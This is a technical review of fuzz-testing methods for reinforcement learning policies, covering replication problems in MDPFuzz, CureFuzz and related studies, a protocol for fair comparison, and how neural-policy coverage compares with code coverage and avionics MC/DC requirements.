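Pang and colleagues ran MDPFuzz three times on each of five models, for 12 hours a run. On average it found between 81 and 162 crashes per model. In CARLA, about one mutated input in 21 made the reinforcement learning policy crash, compared with about one in 6,600 in Coop Navi.

Running the fuzzer without the density measure tested what that measure contributed. This version kept an input only if it lowered the reward, and it found fewer crashes than the full version. On ACAS Xu, the reward-only version ran out of inputs early, while the full version found another 37 crashes in the last eight hours.

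Pang and colleagues also plotted the estimated distributions of states in CARLA and found that the full version covered a larger area. This is weak evidence because the plots show the same Gaussian mixtures that guided the search, and a fuzzer that keeps low-density sequences will look well spread out by that measure.

The study did not include a full run of random testing. The closest comparison is the two hours of random sampling before each run, which produced one crash for the reinforcement learning policy in CARLA. At that rate, 12 hours would produce six crashes, compared with MDPFuzz's 162. Even if the true figure were several times higher, MDPFuzz would still have found far more crashes on this policy. But the difference could come entirely from the mutations, the energy estimates or the reward condition rather than the density measure.

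### The replication

Mazouni and colleagues checked these results by running the original code, with and without repairs. They then reimplemented the method from scratch and tested it on more tasks.

The original code had one more bug in Coop Navi, besides the faulty pool there and the ineffective mutations in BipedalWalker. To estimate the energy of each starting state, the program changed the state slightly but never restarted the simulator from the changed state. If someone had repaired only the pool, every energy from the sampling phase would have been zero.

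The baseline had a more serious problem. A fair test needs an ablated fuzzer, the same program with one component removed. The released code included one only for BipedalWalker, and it still did all the computation for the guidance, calculating the densities and then ignoring them. When Mazouni and colleagues asked about the missing baselines, Pang and colleagues suggested changing only the condition for keeping inputs, which would leave the same calculation in place. Mazouni and colleagues suspect that the original comparison worked this way.

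They removed the calculation and ran each version three times. With the bugs repaired, the fuzzer without it found more crashes than MDPFuzz on ACAS Xu, Coop Navi and BipedalWalker, but fewer on CARLA. With the bugs left in, MDPFuzz found more crashes on Coop Navi, as it had in the original study, which suggests that the bugs affected that study's Coop Navi results. Repairing the mutations in BipedalWalker made no difference.

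Much of the ablated fuzzer's advantage was speed. On most tasks it needed less than six hours to run as many tests as MDPFuzz ran in 12. In CARLA, where the simulator takes up most of the time, it needed 16 hours to match 24 hours of MDPFuzz.

For the second stage, Mazouni and colleagues gave every method the same number of tests, 5,000, which removes the effect of speed. They added CartPole (balancing a pole on a cart), LunarLander and Taxi to the original four tasks, and included random testing. They repeated every run five times, or three times in CARLA.

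Both fuzzers found more failures than random testing on six of the seven tasks, but the density measure did not help on any task. The ablated fuzzer found 175% more failures than MDPFuzz on ACAS Xu, though its results there varied a lot between runs, and 33% more on CARLA. On the other tasks it did at least as well. CARLA had been the only task in the first stage where the density measure seemed to help, but that benefit did not appear in the rewritten version. The density calculations more than doubled the total running time on every task except CARLA.

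Poorly chosen settings do not seem to explain the result. Mazouni and colleagues tried three thresholds and 20 combinations of the other two settings, and none was consistently better. Most densities were close to either zero or infinity, as one would expect from a formula that multiplies hundreds of ratios, so changing the threshold hardly affected which sequences counted as new.

On LunarLander, unlike the other six tasks, all three methods found about the same number of failures. The LunarLander policy failed from only about 0.5% of starts, which made it the hardest of the seven to test. Mazouni and colleagues mapped its failures with 4 million evenly spaced inputs and found that the failures were concentrated in certain regions, which should have given a fuzzer an advantage. The fuzzers may have had none because both put failing inputs in a separate set, so they never search directly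 around a failure they have found.

### CureFuzz's reported gains

He and colleagues reported much better results for CureFuzz, which scores novelty by prediction error. They tested the same five models as Pang and colleagues, with five 12-hour runs each. The table gives the average number of crashes.

| Model | MDPFuzz | G-Model | CureFuzz | CureFuzz without curiosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA, reinforcement learning | 120 | 158 | 295 | 46 |
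| CARLA, imitation learning | 86 | 113 | 181 | 53 |
| ACAS Xu | 183 | 138 | 268 | 46 |
| Coop Navi | 52 | 185 | 85 | 29 |
| BipedalWalker | 126 | 281 | 658 | 367 |

The last two columns are the most relevant because they compare CureFuzz with its ablated version. The curiosity score raised the number of crashes by between 79% and more than 500%. It also takes little compute; in BipedalWalker, CureFuzz spent 0.011 seconds per test choosing and evaluating inputs, while MDPFuzz spent 0.970 seconds. Taken at face value, these results are the best published evidence that guidance by state novelty finds more failures.

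The comparison by He and colleagues did not include random testing, so the table can't show whether any of the four methods was better than drawing new inputs at random. They also reused Pang and colleagues' mutation code, and their software is built on the original MDPFuzz code, according to the study's public repository, soarsmu's *ICSE-2024 Replication Package for CUREFUZZ*. The study appeared a few months before the replication made the bugs in that code public, so some of those bugs may have affected the study's results.

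### Six methods under the same conditions

Kang and colleagues compared five fuzzers with random testing on MountainCar, BipedalWalker and CARLA. They ran each method five times on each task, for 12 hours per run, and counted a crash only if a second policy completed the task from the same input. They call the quality-diversity search that fills a grid of behaviours QDFuzz.

| Method | MountainCar | BipedalWalker | CARLA |
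|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 5,731 | 8,026 | 157 |
| MDPFuzz | 5,861 | 11,945 | 291 |
| QDFuzz | 5,455 | 7,330 | 195 |
| G-Model | 1,210 | 1,050 | 188 |
| CureFuzz | 1,045 | 1,000 | 140 |
| SeqDivFuzz | 1,048 | 97 | 77 |

MDPFuzz found the most unique crashes on all three tasks. Random testing came second on two of them and beat CureFuzz and SeqDivFuzz everywhere.

CureFuzz found exactly 1,000 crashes in every run on BipedalWalker, the same as the number of starting inputs. Kang and colleagues explain that CureFuzz and SeqDivFuzz discard inputs so aggressively that they run out early, within four hours on MountainCar and eight on BipedalWalker. Each starting input could apparently lead to only one crash, a limit that He and colleagues' published algorithm does not have. CureFuzz's low score may therefore result from how this version removes inputs from the pool, so it is not good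 evidence against curiosity as a guide.

MDPFuzz's lead over random testing is also less certain than it looks from the averages. In CARLA, the standard deviation of its crash count was about 160, or 55% of the average. With five runs, the 95% confidence interval for the average is about 92 to 490, which includes random testing's 157. On MountainCar, the gap is 130 crashes and the two methods' standard deviations are about 105 and 155, so the gap could easily be due to chance. The gap is clearly larger than the variation between runs only on BipedalWalker, where it is 3,919.

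Kang and colleagues report a statistically significant advantage for MDPFuzz, but they draw a single conclusion for all three tasks together. They used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the differences between paired runs. With five pairs per task, the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/2⁵ = 0.0625, even if one method wins every time. The test therefore could not have shown a significant difference on any single task at the usual threshold of 0.05.

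### More tests, or more failures per test?

Kang and colleagues attribute MDPFuzz's success largely to its speed. Their own figures point to a different explanation, because MDPFuzz ran fewer tests than random testing on every task. The number of crashes is the number of tests multiplied by the crashes per test, so the ratio between two methods splits into two factors:

crashes A / crashes B = (tests A / tests B) × (crash rate A / crash rate B)

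On BipedalWalker, random testing ran 444,764 tests, and 1.80% of them crashed. MDPFuzz ran 359,301 tests, and 3.32% crashed. MDPFuzz therefore ran 0.81 times as many tests at 1.84 times the crash rate, so it found 49% more crashes (0.81 × 1.84 = 1.49).

| Task | Tests, MDPFuzz / random | Crash rate, MDPFuzz / random | Crashes, MDPFuzz / random |
|---|---|---|---|
| MountainCar | 0.71 | 1.44 | 1.02 |
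| BipedalWalker | 0.81 | 1.84 | 1.49 |
| CARLA | 0.80 | 2.31 | 1.85 |

Random testing found 8,026 crashes on BipedalWalker, but it would have found about 6,484 if it had run only as many tests as MDPFuzz. Compared with random testing, MDPFuzz therefore found about 1,542 fewer crashes because it was slower and 5,461 more because a higher share of its tests caused crashes, for a net gain of 3,919. MDPFuzz was faster than several of the other fuzzers, but it beat random testing because it chose inputs that were more likely to cause a crash.

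On BipedalWalker, 5.56% of QDFuzz's tests crashed, the highest rate of any method, but it ran only 131,919 tests and found fewer crashes in total than random testing. With a slower simulator, QDFuzz's own calculations would take a smaller share of the time, and it might do better than random testing. This happened in CARLA, although QDFuzz's results there varied even more than MDPFuzz's.

Kang and colleagues also measured how many mutations it took to trigger a crash. On MountainCar, MDPFuzz, QDFuzz and SeqDivFuzz needed about one on average. This figure presumably counts the mutations between a crashing input and its original starting input, because MDPFuzz ran 76 tests for every crash. If so, most crashes were one small mutation away from an input in the initial pool. A rule for adding new inputs to the pool can do little to find such crashes, because it helps only when a failure is several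 mutations away.

### Which version of MDPFuzz won?

MDPFuzz's higher crash rate would support coverage guidance only if the density measure was switched on. Kang and colleagues say they used the updated version, and cite the replication's finding that a simpler fuzzer often does better. But the replication's PyPI page, *Replicate of MDPFuzz*, lists fuzzing with the Gaussian mixtures that measure density, fuzzing without them, and random testing, so using the updated version doesn't establish that the measure was on.

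The speed of Kang and colleagues' runs suggests that the density measure was switched off. On BipedalWalker, their version of MDPFuzz took 0.12 seconds per test, including the simulation. When He and colleagues measured MDPFuzz earlier, its analysis alone took 0.97 seconds per test, which would limit a 12-hour run to about 44,500 tests. Kang and colleagues ran eight times as many. They also describe MDPFuzz's guidance as lightweight and contrast it with methods that spend a lot of time computing coverage. None of this is conclusive, since faster code or parallel runs could also explain the difference in speed.

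The result does not show that coverage guidance works, whether or not the density measure was on. If it was off, MDPFuzz did better using only reward and energy. If it was on, there was no version without it to show how much of the advantage came from the density measure.

### How varied the crashes were

Kang and colleagues also grouped the crashes in two ways, by input and by the policy's behaviour. The methods ranked quite differently by number of behaviour groups than by number of crashes. On BipedalWalker, the crashes fell into an average of 16.4 behaviour groups for QDFuzz, 15.8 for random testing and 13.0 for MDPFuzz. In CARLA, G-Model's crashes formed 10.4 groups, while MDPFuzz's formed only two.

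The paper is inconsistent about SeqDivFuzz's diversity scores on BipedalWalker. One passage gives it the highest output diversity, with a score of 8, but the results table lists 8.0 as its input diversity and 2.0 as its output diversity. The rest of the text agrees with the table. The difference matters because the abstract describes SeqDivFuzz as uncovering diverse crash behaviours. If the table is right, its crashes on BipedalWalker came from varied terrain but ended in only two kinds of fall.

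Kang and colleagues infer from the small overlap between the methods' crash-causing starts that the methods explore different regions. This may be true, but most of the inputs consist of continuous numbers, so two runs of the same fuzzer would also rarely produce identical starts. A fairer check would measure the overlap between two runs of one method and count nearby starts as the same. If different fuzzers still overlapped less than repeated runs of one fuzzer did, combining them would be worthwhile.

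### Using the failures for retraining and monitoring

A tester may care more about how useful the failures are than about how many there are. Pang and colleagues used MDPFuzz's crashes to retrain the ACAS Xu networks, after labelling the correct actions by hand. MDPFuzz then found 29 crashes in 12 hours, down from 139, and the average reward on 3,000 ordinary starts stayed the same. Using CureFuzz in the same way, He and colleagues reported 73% fewer crashes. In both studies, the same fuzzer supplied the training examples and tested the retrained networks, so the networks may have learned to avoid only the kinds of crash that this fuzzer tends to find.

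To check for this, Kang and colleagues retrained the BipedalWalker policy on each method's crashes and then tested it with all six methods. The training data had 10,000 steps from crashes and 90,000 normal steps. Each crash step was weighted ten times as heavily as a normal one, so crashes made up about 53% of the total weight.

The results depended heavily on the testing method. After the policy was trained on CureFuzz's crashes, QDFuzz found 58% fewer crashes than before, but random testing found 48% more, so testing with QDFuzz alone would have made the repair look successful. Finding more crashes also didn't guarantee better training data. SeqDivFuzz found only 85 crashes, but they were the only set that improved the policy under all six testing methods, by 2% to 80%. MDPFuzz found 8,952, and training on them made the policy worse when tested with SeqDivFuzz.

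Retraining can also replace old failures with new ones. Kang and colleagues tested the original policy and each repaired policy on the same 1,000 random configurations. The original failed on 16, and the policy retrained on MDPFuzz's crashes failed on 13. Its regression rate of 0.9% implies that nine of those 13 were configurations the original had handled, so retraining fixed 12 failures and introduced nine.

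Retraining can use the varied successful runs that a search can produce, as well as crashes. The policy can learn from the successful runs as it would from an expert's demonstrations.

Developers can also use failures to train a monitor, a separate program that warns of a crash while the policy is running. Kang and colleagues trained a classifier on 25-step stretches from BipedalWalker, of which 30% came just before a crash. It was right in 93% to 100% of cases, even when the training and test crashes came from different methods. A classifier that always predicted safety would have been right 70% of the time.

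Random testing was almost as good as fuzzing for training monitors. On every test set, monitors trained on its crashes scored within 0.7 percentage points of those trained on MDPFuzz's. The task was also fairly easy, because the last 25 steps before a fall may show a robot that is already falling. In use, false alarms would matter more than accuracy. With a false alarm rate of 0.24% per 25-step stretch, a safe 300-step episode has about a 3% chance of at least one false alarm, if the 12 stretches are independent. Most alarms would be false, because the policy crashes in only 1.6% of random episodes.

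### A protocol for comparing methods

These studies disagree partly because they used different baselines, budgets and ways of counting. A tester checking whether coverage guidance is worthwhile for a particular policy can avoid most of these problems by planning the comparison as follows.

1. **Run random testing and several reduced versions of the fuzzer.** For the combined loop with activation patterns and grid cells, the reduced versions are one that uses only patterns, one that uses only cells, and one that never adds to the pool. A useful further control adds inputs at random, at the same rate as the full fuzzer. If this version finds as many failures, the coverage measures are not picking out better inputs. Each reduced version must skip the calculations it doesn't use.

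2. **Give every method the same starting inputs, mutation operator and oracle.** The tester should fix the simulator's random seed where possible, and check the program on a few inputs with known results. The bugs in MDPFuzz's code went unnoticed partly because the fuzzer still found crashes.

3. **Compare the methods after the same number of tests and again after the same time.** Equal test counts show whether the guidance selects better inputs, and equal time shows whether it is worth its cost. Every episode should count towards the total, including those that estimate energy. If an episode takes t seconds and the guidance adds c seconds, the guided fuzzer finds more failures in the same time only if

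   guided failure rate / unguided failure rate > 1 + c/t

In Kang and colleagues' random testing, t was about 0.1 seconds on BipedalWalker and 18 seconds in CARLA. Given the analysis times He and colleagues measured for MDPFuzz, its failure rate would have to be 11 times higher on BipedalWalker but only 5% higher in CARLA. For CureFuzz on BipedalWalker, it would have to be about 11% higher. These thresholds are approximate because the times come from different computers. Still, they show why the same measure can be too slow to be useful with one simulator but fast enough with another.

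4. **Repeat the runs often enough for the variation between them.** With results as variable as MDPFuzz's in CARLA, a tester would need about a dozen runs of each method for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 134 crashes. For two methods with 12-hour runs, that takes 12 days on one machine. The tester should report each task separately, with the spread as well as the average.

5. **Count distinct failures.** This means removing the failures that no policy could avoid, grouping the rest by behaviour, and checking whether the ranking holds when the groups are larger or smaller. A method with more failures also has more chances to fill a group. To correct for this in CARLA, the tester could draw 150 crashes at random from each method, count the groups, and average over many such draws.

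6. **Test the finished policy, or one that fails about as rarely.** *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* is aimed specifically at well-trained agents, for which random testing may find very little. If a BipedalWalker policy failed once in 100,000 episodes, random testing would find four or five failures in a 12-hour run of the size that Kang and colleagues used. Guidance would have much more room to help there than with a policy that fails in 1.6% of episodes, but its success on the weaker policy would not prove that it does.

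7. **Judge any repair with methods that did not supply the training data.** These should include random testing on a fixed set of inputs, large enough to show a real change. If the true failure rate is 1.6%, the number of failures in 1,000 random inputs will typically vary by about four either way, so a drop from 16 to 13 could easily be chance. The tester should also list the inputs that the old policy handled and the new one does not.

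## How policy coverage compares with code coverage

The table compares code coverage in ordinary software with the two kinds of coverage that testers measure for a policy.

| | Code coverage | Activation coverage | State coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the tester counts | Statements, branches or conditions | Neurons or activation patterns | Cells of the state space |
| Who fixed the list | The programmers, by writing the code | The training process, plus the tester's threshold | The tester, by choosing variables and bins |
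| Can tests reach 100%? | Sometimes, and people can inspect what is left | Often easily for neurons; for patterns the total is usually unknown | Seldom, because many cells are impossible or the policy avoids them |
| What a tester learns from an uncovered item | A particular piece of code has had no test | Some combination of neurons has not occurred | A situation that people can describe has not occurred |
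| Is one visit enough? | No | No | No |

Full coverage is rare in ordinary software too. Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014), in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, studied five large Java programs whose developers' tests ran between 27% and 91% of the statements. Unlike with a neural network policy, though, a programmer can read the code that the tests didn't run.

The main argument for code coverage is that a test cannot reveal a bug in a line it never executes, but executing the line once may not reveal the bug either. For example, a line that divides a total by a count fails only when the count is 0. Böhme, Szekeres and Metzman (2022), in *On the Reliability of Coverage-Based Fuzzer Benchmarking*, point out that some bugs appear only after a particular sequence of statements. They cite a study of random testing in which more than half of the bugs turned up in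 the last two thirds of the run, while branch coverage rose only from 90% to 94%.

### Neurons and statements

Tests cannot detect an error in the outgoing weights of a neuron that never switches on, just as they cannot detect a bug in a statement that never runs. A ReLU neuron that is off outputs zero, so its outgoing weights have no effect. In the toy braking policy, the force is u = h₁ + h₂ + 6h₃, and h₃ is on only at velocities above 0.5. If every test stays below that speed, changing the 6 to −6 would not alter any test result. At position 0.9 and velocity 0.7, however, the change would cut the braking force from 3 to 0.6.

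Policy coverage is harder to act on than code coverage. A programmer wrote each statement for a purpose, so an unexecuted one usually suggests a missing test. Nobody gave the neuron h₃ a purpose, although in a network this small a tester can work out that it responds to speed. In a network with thousands of neurons, there may be no such description. A programmer can also often repair a statement on its own because its effect is local, while a bad action usually depends on many weights at once.

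### Patterns and paths

An activation pattern lists which neurons were on, much as a path through a program lists which way each branch went.

A pattern is easier to check than a program path in one respect. The toy policy uses a single linear formula throughout a region, so its lowest and highest outputs there are at the region's corners. In region 110, where the braking force is 2p, the corners (p, v) are (0, 0), (0.5, 0.5), (1, 0.5) and (1, −1), and the forces are 0, 1, 2 and 2. These four calculations give the full range of forces in the region. This shortcut doesn't work for program paths in general, because the code along a path can contain any arithmetic. But the corners only show what the policy can do in one step, and whether the car crashes depends on the rest of the episode.

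A new pattern is also weaker evidence of new behaviour than a new path is. The two sides of an if-statement can do different things, but a ReLU network's output never jumps where a neuron switches. The toy policy's formula changes from p + v to 2p at the line p = v, where both formulas give the same force. A policy that picks the action with the highest score can change its choice suddenly, but this can happen inside a region as easily as at a border.

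In software, path counts are also a poor guide to which fuzzer finds more bugs. Böhme and colleagues measured how often coverage and bug counts favour the same fuzzer, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. For pairs of fuzzers that differed very clearly in both coverage and bugs found, agreement was 0.87 when coverage was counted in branches but only 0.24 when it was counted in unique paths, as AFL does. They advise against using such fuzzer-specific counts to compare fuzzers.

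### State cells and input partitions

State cells resemble the partitions into which software testers divide a program's inputs. If a ticket machine has one price for children under 12, one for adults and one for people over 65, a tester can divide ages into those three groups, test one age from each, and also test the ages at the borders. One test per group is reasonable because the specification requires the program to treat everyone in a group alike.

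Equal bins have no such justification. Suppose a car travels at 20 metres a second and can brake at 8 metres per second squared. It needs 20²/(2 × 8) = 25 metres to stop. A bin for gaps of 20 to 30 metres would include both an obstacle at 22 metres, which the car can't avoid by braking, and one at 28 metres, which it can. If the tester puts a boundary at the stopping distance, the bins become much more like real partitions, because the correct behaviour differs on the two sides. The policy may still treat two states in the same bin differently, since nobody programmed it to follow the partition.

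An empty cell is also harder to interpret than an untried age, because the policy's own actions affect which cells an episode reaches. The tests may have been too narrow, the situation may be impossible, or the policy may be good at avoiding it.

### Does code coverage predict how many bugs the tests find?

Even in software, where the argument for coverage is stronger, researchers disagree about how well it predicts the bugs that tests will find. Inozemtseva and Holmes made 31,000 test suites, in fixed sizes from 3 to 3,000 tests, by drawing at random from the developers' own tests. They measured how well each suite found faults by mutation testing, in which a tool makes many copies of the program with one small error in each, such as a reversed condition, and counts how many of the errors the tests detect.

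Each suite received a raw score, which is the share of all detectable errors that it caught, and a normalised score, which is the share it caught within the code it ran. If errors are evenly spread, a suite that runs half of the code and catches 80% of the errors there has a raw score of 40%, while one that runs 60% and catches 70% has a raw score of 42%. The second suite has higher coverage and a higher raw score, but the first has a higher normalised score because it tests the code it runs more thoroughly.

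Across suites of all sizes, coverage had a correlation of 0.79 to 0.95 with the raw score. Much of this correlation arises because larger suites run more code and catch more errors. Among suites of the same size, the correlation was always lower. For Joda Time, a library for dates and times, it fell from at least 0.80 to almost zero. For Apache POI, which handles Microsoft documents, it fell from 0.94 to between 0.46 and 0.85, depending on suite size. Correlations with the normalised score were generally low once size was fixed. Stricter kinds of coverage did not help, because statement, decision and condition coverage rose and fell almost together.

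Inozemtseva and Holmes conclude that low coverage can reveal under-tested code, but that aiming for a fixed coverage target is unlikely to produce an effective test suite. This matters for neural networks because Guo and colleagues describe coverage-guided testing that may stop at a preset coverage level.

Chen, Gopinath and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set*, argue that researchers should not hold suite size fixed in this way, because the resulting suites are unrealistic. Developers may write a test for each function or use case rather than draw tests at random, so size and coverage grow together. Random suites of the same size may also differ too little in coverage for a correlation to be meaningful. An earlier study of 250 Java projects by Gopinath and others found a strong correlation between statement coverage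 and the detection of seeded errors. Adding suite size to the model did not improve its predictions.

The same caution applies to studies of activation coverage. Coverage may still be useful for choosing tests even if it doesn't correlate with failures across random test sets of equal size. A more direct check is to compare the failures found by a test set chosen by coverage with those found by a random set of the same size.

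### Does it rank fuzzers correctly?

Böhme and colleagues ran each of ten fuzzers on each of 24 C programs 20 times, for 23 hours per run. Automatic grouping and manual checking reduced the 341,595 bug reports to 235 distinct bugs. During a run, coverage and the number of bugs found rose together, with an average correlation of 0.91.

That figure is less impressive than it sounds, because both totals can only go up. Suppose fuzzer A has reached 1,000, 1,100 and 1,200 branches and found 2, 3 and 4 bugs after one, two and three hours. Fuzzer B has reached 1,300, 1,400 and 1,500 branches and found 1, 2 and 3 bugs at the same times. Coverage and bugs are perfectly correlated within each run, yet A has always found more bugs than B despite reaching fewer branches.

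Böhme and colleagues ranked the fuzzers by coverage and by bugs found, and the two rankings had a correlation of only about 0.5. For most pairs of fuzzers with statistically significant differences on both measures, the one with more coverage found fewer bugs in 10% to 20% of the programs.

Later work is more favorable to coverage. *In Bugs We Trust* (Madadi, Lee and colleagues, 2026), which Böhme also co-wrote, examined whether the bug rankings were themselves reliable. The study repeatedly split the test programs into two random halves, ranked the fuzzers on each half, and compared the rankings. It used the earlier data from FuzzBench, Google's platform for comparing fuzzers, and new runs on Magma, a collection of programs with known bugs.

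| Ranking on one half | Ranking on the other half | Correlation, FuzzBench | Correlation, Magma |
|---|---|---|---|
| By coverage | By coverage | 0.84 | 0.78 |
| By bugs | By bugs | 0.37 | 0.60 |
| By coverage | By bugs | 0.63 | 0.61 |

On FuzzBench, coverage on half of the programs predicted how fuzzers would rank by bugs found on the other half better than bug counts on the first half did. Bugs are so rare in FuzzBench that a few lucky finds can change a fuzzer's rank. On Magma, where bugs are more plentiful, coverage and bug counts predicted the ranking about equally well. Noise in the bug counts may therefore explain part of the disagreement in the earlier study.

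Madadi and colleagues' result does not justify judging fuzzers by coverage instead of bugs. *SoK* (Schloegel, Bars and colleagues, 2024), a review of 150 fuzzing papers, sets out the established guidelines, which recommend judging fuzzers by the bugs they find and using code coverage as a secondary measure. The case for using policy coverage in place of failures is even weaker, because nobody appears to have made a similar comparison between the two across many tasks.

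Bug rankings based on few programs are noisy, and rankings in policy studies may be too. With only three programs in each half, the correlation between the two halves' bug rankings was 0.15 on FuzzBench and 0.37 on Magma. Kang and colleagues compared six methods on only three tasks in total.

### Why avionics rules require coverage

Inozemtseva and Holmes note that DO-178B, a standard for airborne software, requires full modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) for the most critical programs. Sun, Huang and colleagues report in *Structural Test Coverage Criteria for Deep Neural Networks* that that standard's successor, DO-178C, also requires MC/DC.

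Regulators need evidence of how carefully developers worked, as well as test results, partly because testing alone cannot demonstrate extremely low failure rates. Showing with 95% confidence that a program has a dangerous failure less than once in a billion hours would take about 3 billion hours of testing, or some 340,000 years, even if no test failed.

Coverage suits this purpose because an auditor can check it. The code determines the list of items, a tool counts them, and someone else can repeat the count. Avionics testers normally derive their tests from written requirements and then measure which code those tests ran. If some code did not run, a test or a requirement may be missing, or the code may not belong in the aircraft, and someone has to find out which. This process is useful even if coverage poorly predicts how many bugs the tests will find.

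Inozemtseva and Holmes suggest that the MC/DC requirement may raise costs without necessarily improving quality. Their experiment is weak evidence for this because they measured a related criterion, which requires every combination of conditions, and even the developers' complete suites reached only 9% to 70% of it. The study therefore shows little about suites that reach 100%, and some earlier studies found that coverage and fault detection were related only when coverage was very high.

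### What a policy measure would need

Sun and colleagues want neural network coverage criteria that can support safety arguments. But some of the criteria they adapted from MC/DC require the developer to decide how large a change in a neuron's value counts as significant. MC/DC for avionics code doesn't require this decision, because each condition is either true or false.

A policy coverage measure can serve as a release requirement only if its list of items to cover does not depend on the trained weights. Retraining a policy can change every region in which its neurons switch, so 80% pattern coverage before a repair and 85% after it are percentages of different lists. State cells can stay the same if the developer and the regulator agree on them beforehand, based on the conditions in which the policy will operate, such as permitted speeds, weather and distances to other vehicles.

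The tester would also have to resolve each gap, as in avionics. For an empty cell, the tester could start episodes there, show that the situation cannot occur, or prevent the policy from operating in it. An unvisited activation pattern is much harder to resolve, because it may be impossible to tell which situation the pattern represents.

The measure would have to specify how many visits are enough. If n tests drawn at random from a cell all pass, the tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate in that cell is below p once

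(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

At 95% confidence, one passing test only rules out failure rates above 95%. Ruling out a rate of 5% takes 59 tests, all passing, and ruling out 1% takes 299. Ruling out 1% in every cell of a 2,500-cell grid would take 747,500 tests if each episode counted towards one cell. At 18 seconds an episode, roughly the speed of Kang and colleagues' random testing in CARLA, that would take about five months on one machine. The tests must also be random draws that reflect how often situations within the cell occur in use. Inputs from a fuzzer don't meet this requirement because they are selected for other reasons.

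Finally, someone would have to show that the measure exposes inadequate testing. Researchers could take policies with known weaknesses, such as one trained without cyclists, and check whether test sets that miss the weakness leave a visible gap in coverage. Real failures would be better than planted ones, because Schloegel and colleagues report that bugs researchers inject into software are often unrealistically easy for fuzzers to find.

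### Wording a coverage claim

A coverage report can support statements about what the tests reached and what they missed. It can also support a comparison between two test sets for the same policy, if both use the same list of items. This sentence is justified:

In 20,000 randomly drawn episodes, version 12 of the policy entered 1,900 of the 2,500 speed-and-distance cells in the test plan, and the appendix lists the other 600.

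The coverage statement remains true even if the policy has serious faults. It gives the version, the cells and the source of the tests, so a reader can repeat the count and ask about any missing cells.

This sentence is not justified:

"The tests reached 98% of the policy's activation patterns, so the policy will be safe in 98% of driving situations."

The percentage is doubtful because the number of patterns that can occur is usually unknown. Some patterns occur more often than others, so the 2% that the tests missed could account for every drive in heavy rain. A pattern that the tests reached may still contain states from which the policy crashes.

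If none of the 20,000 episodes failed, the tester could add, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 0.015% for starts drawn the same way. That limit comes from the number of random episodes and would be the same if the episodes had entered only half as many cells.
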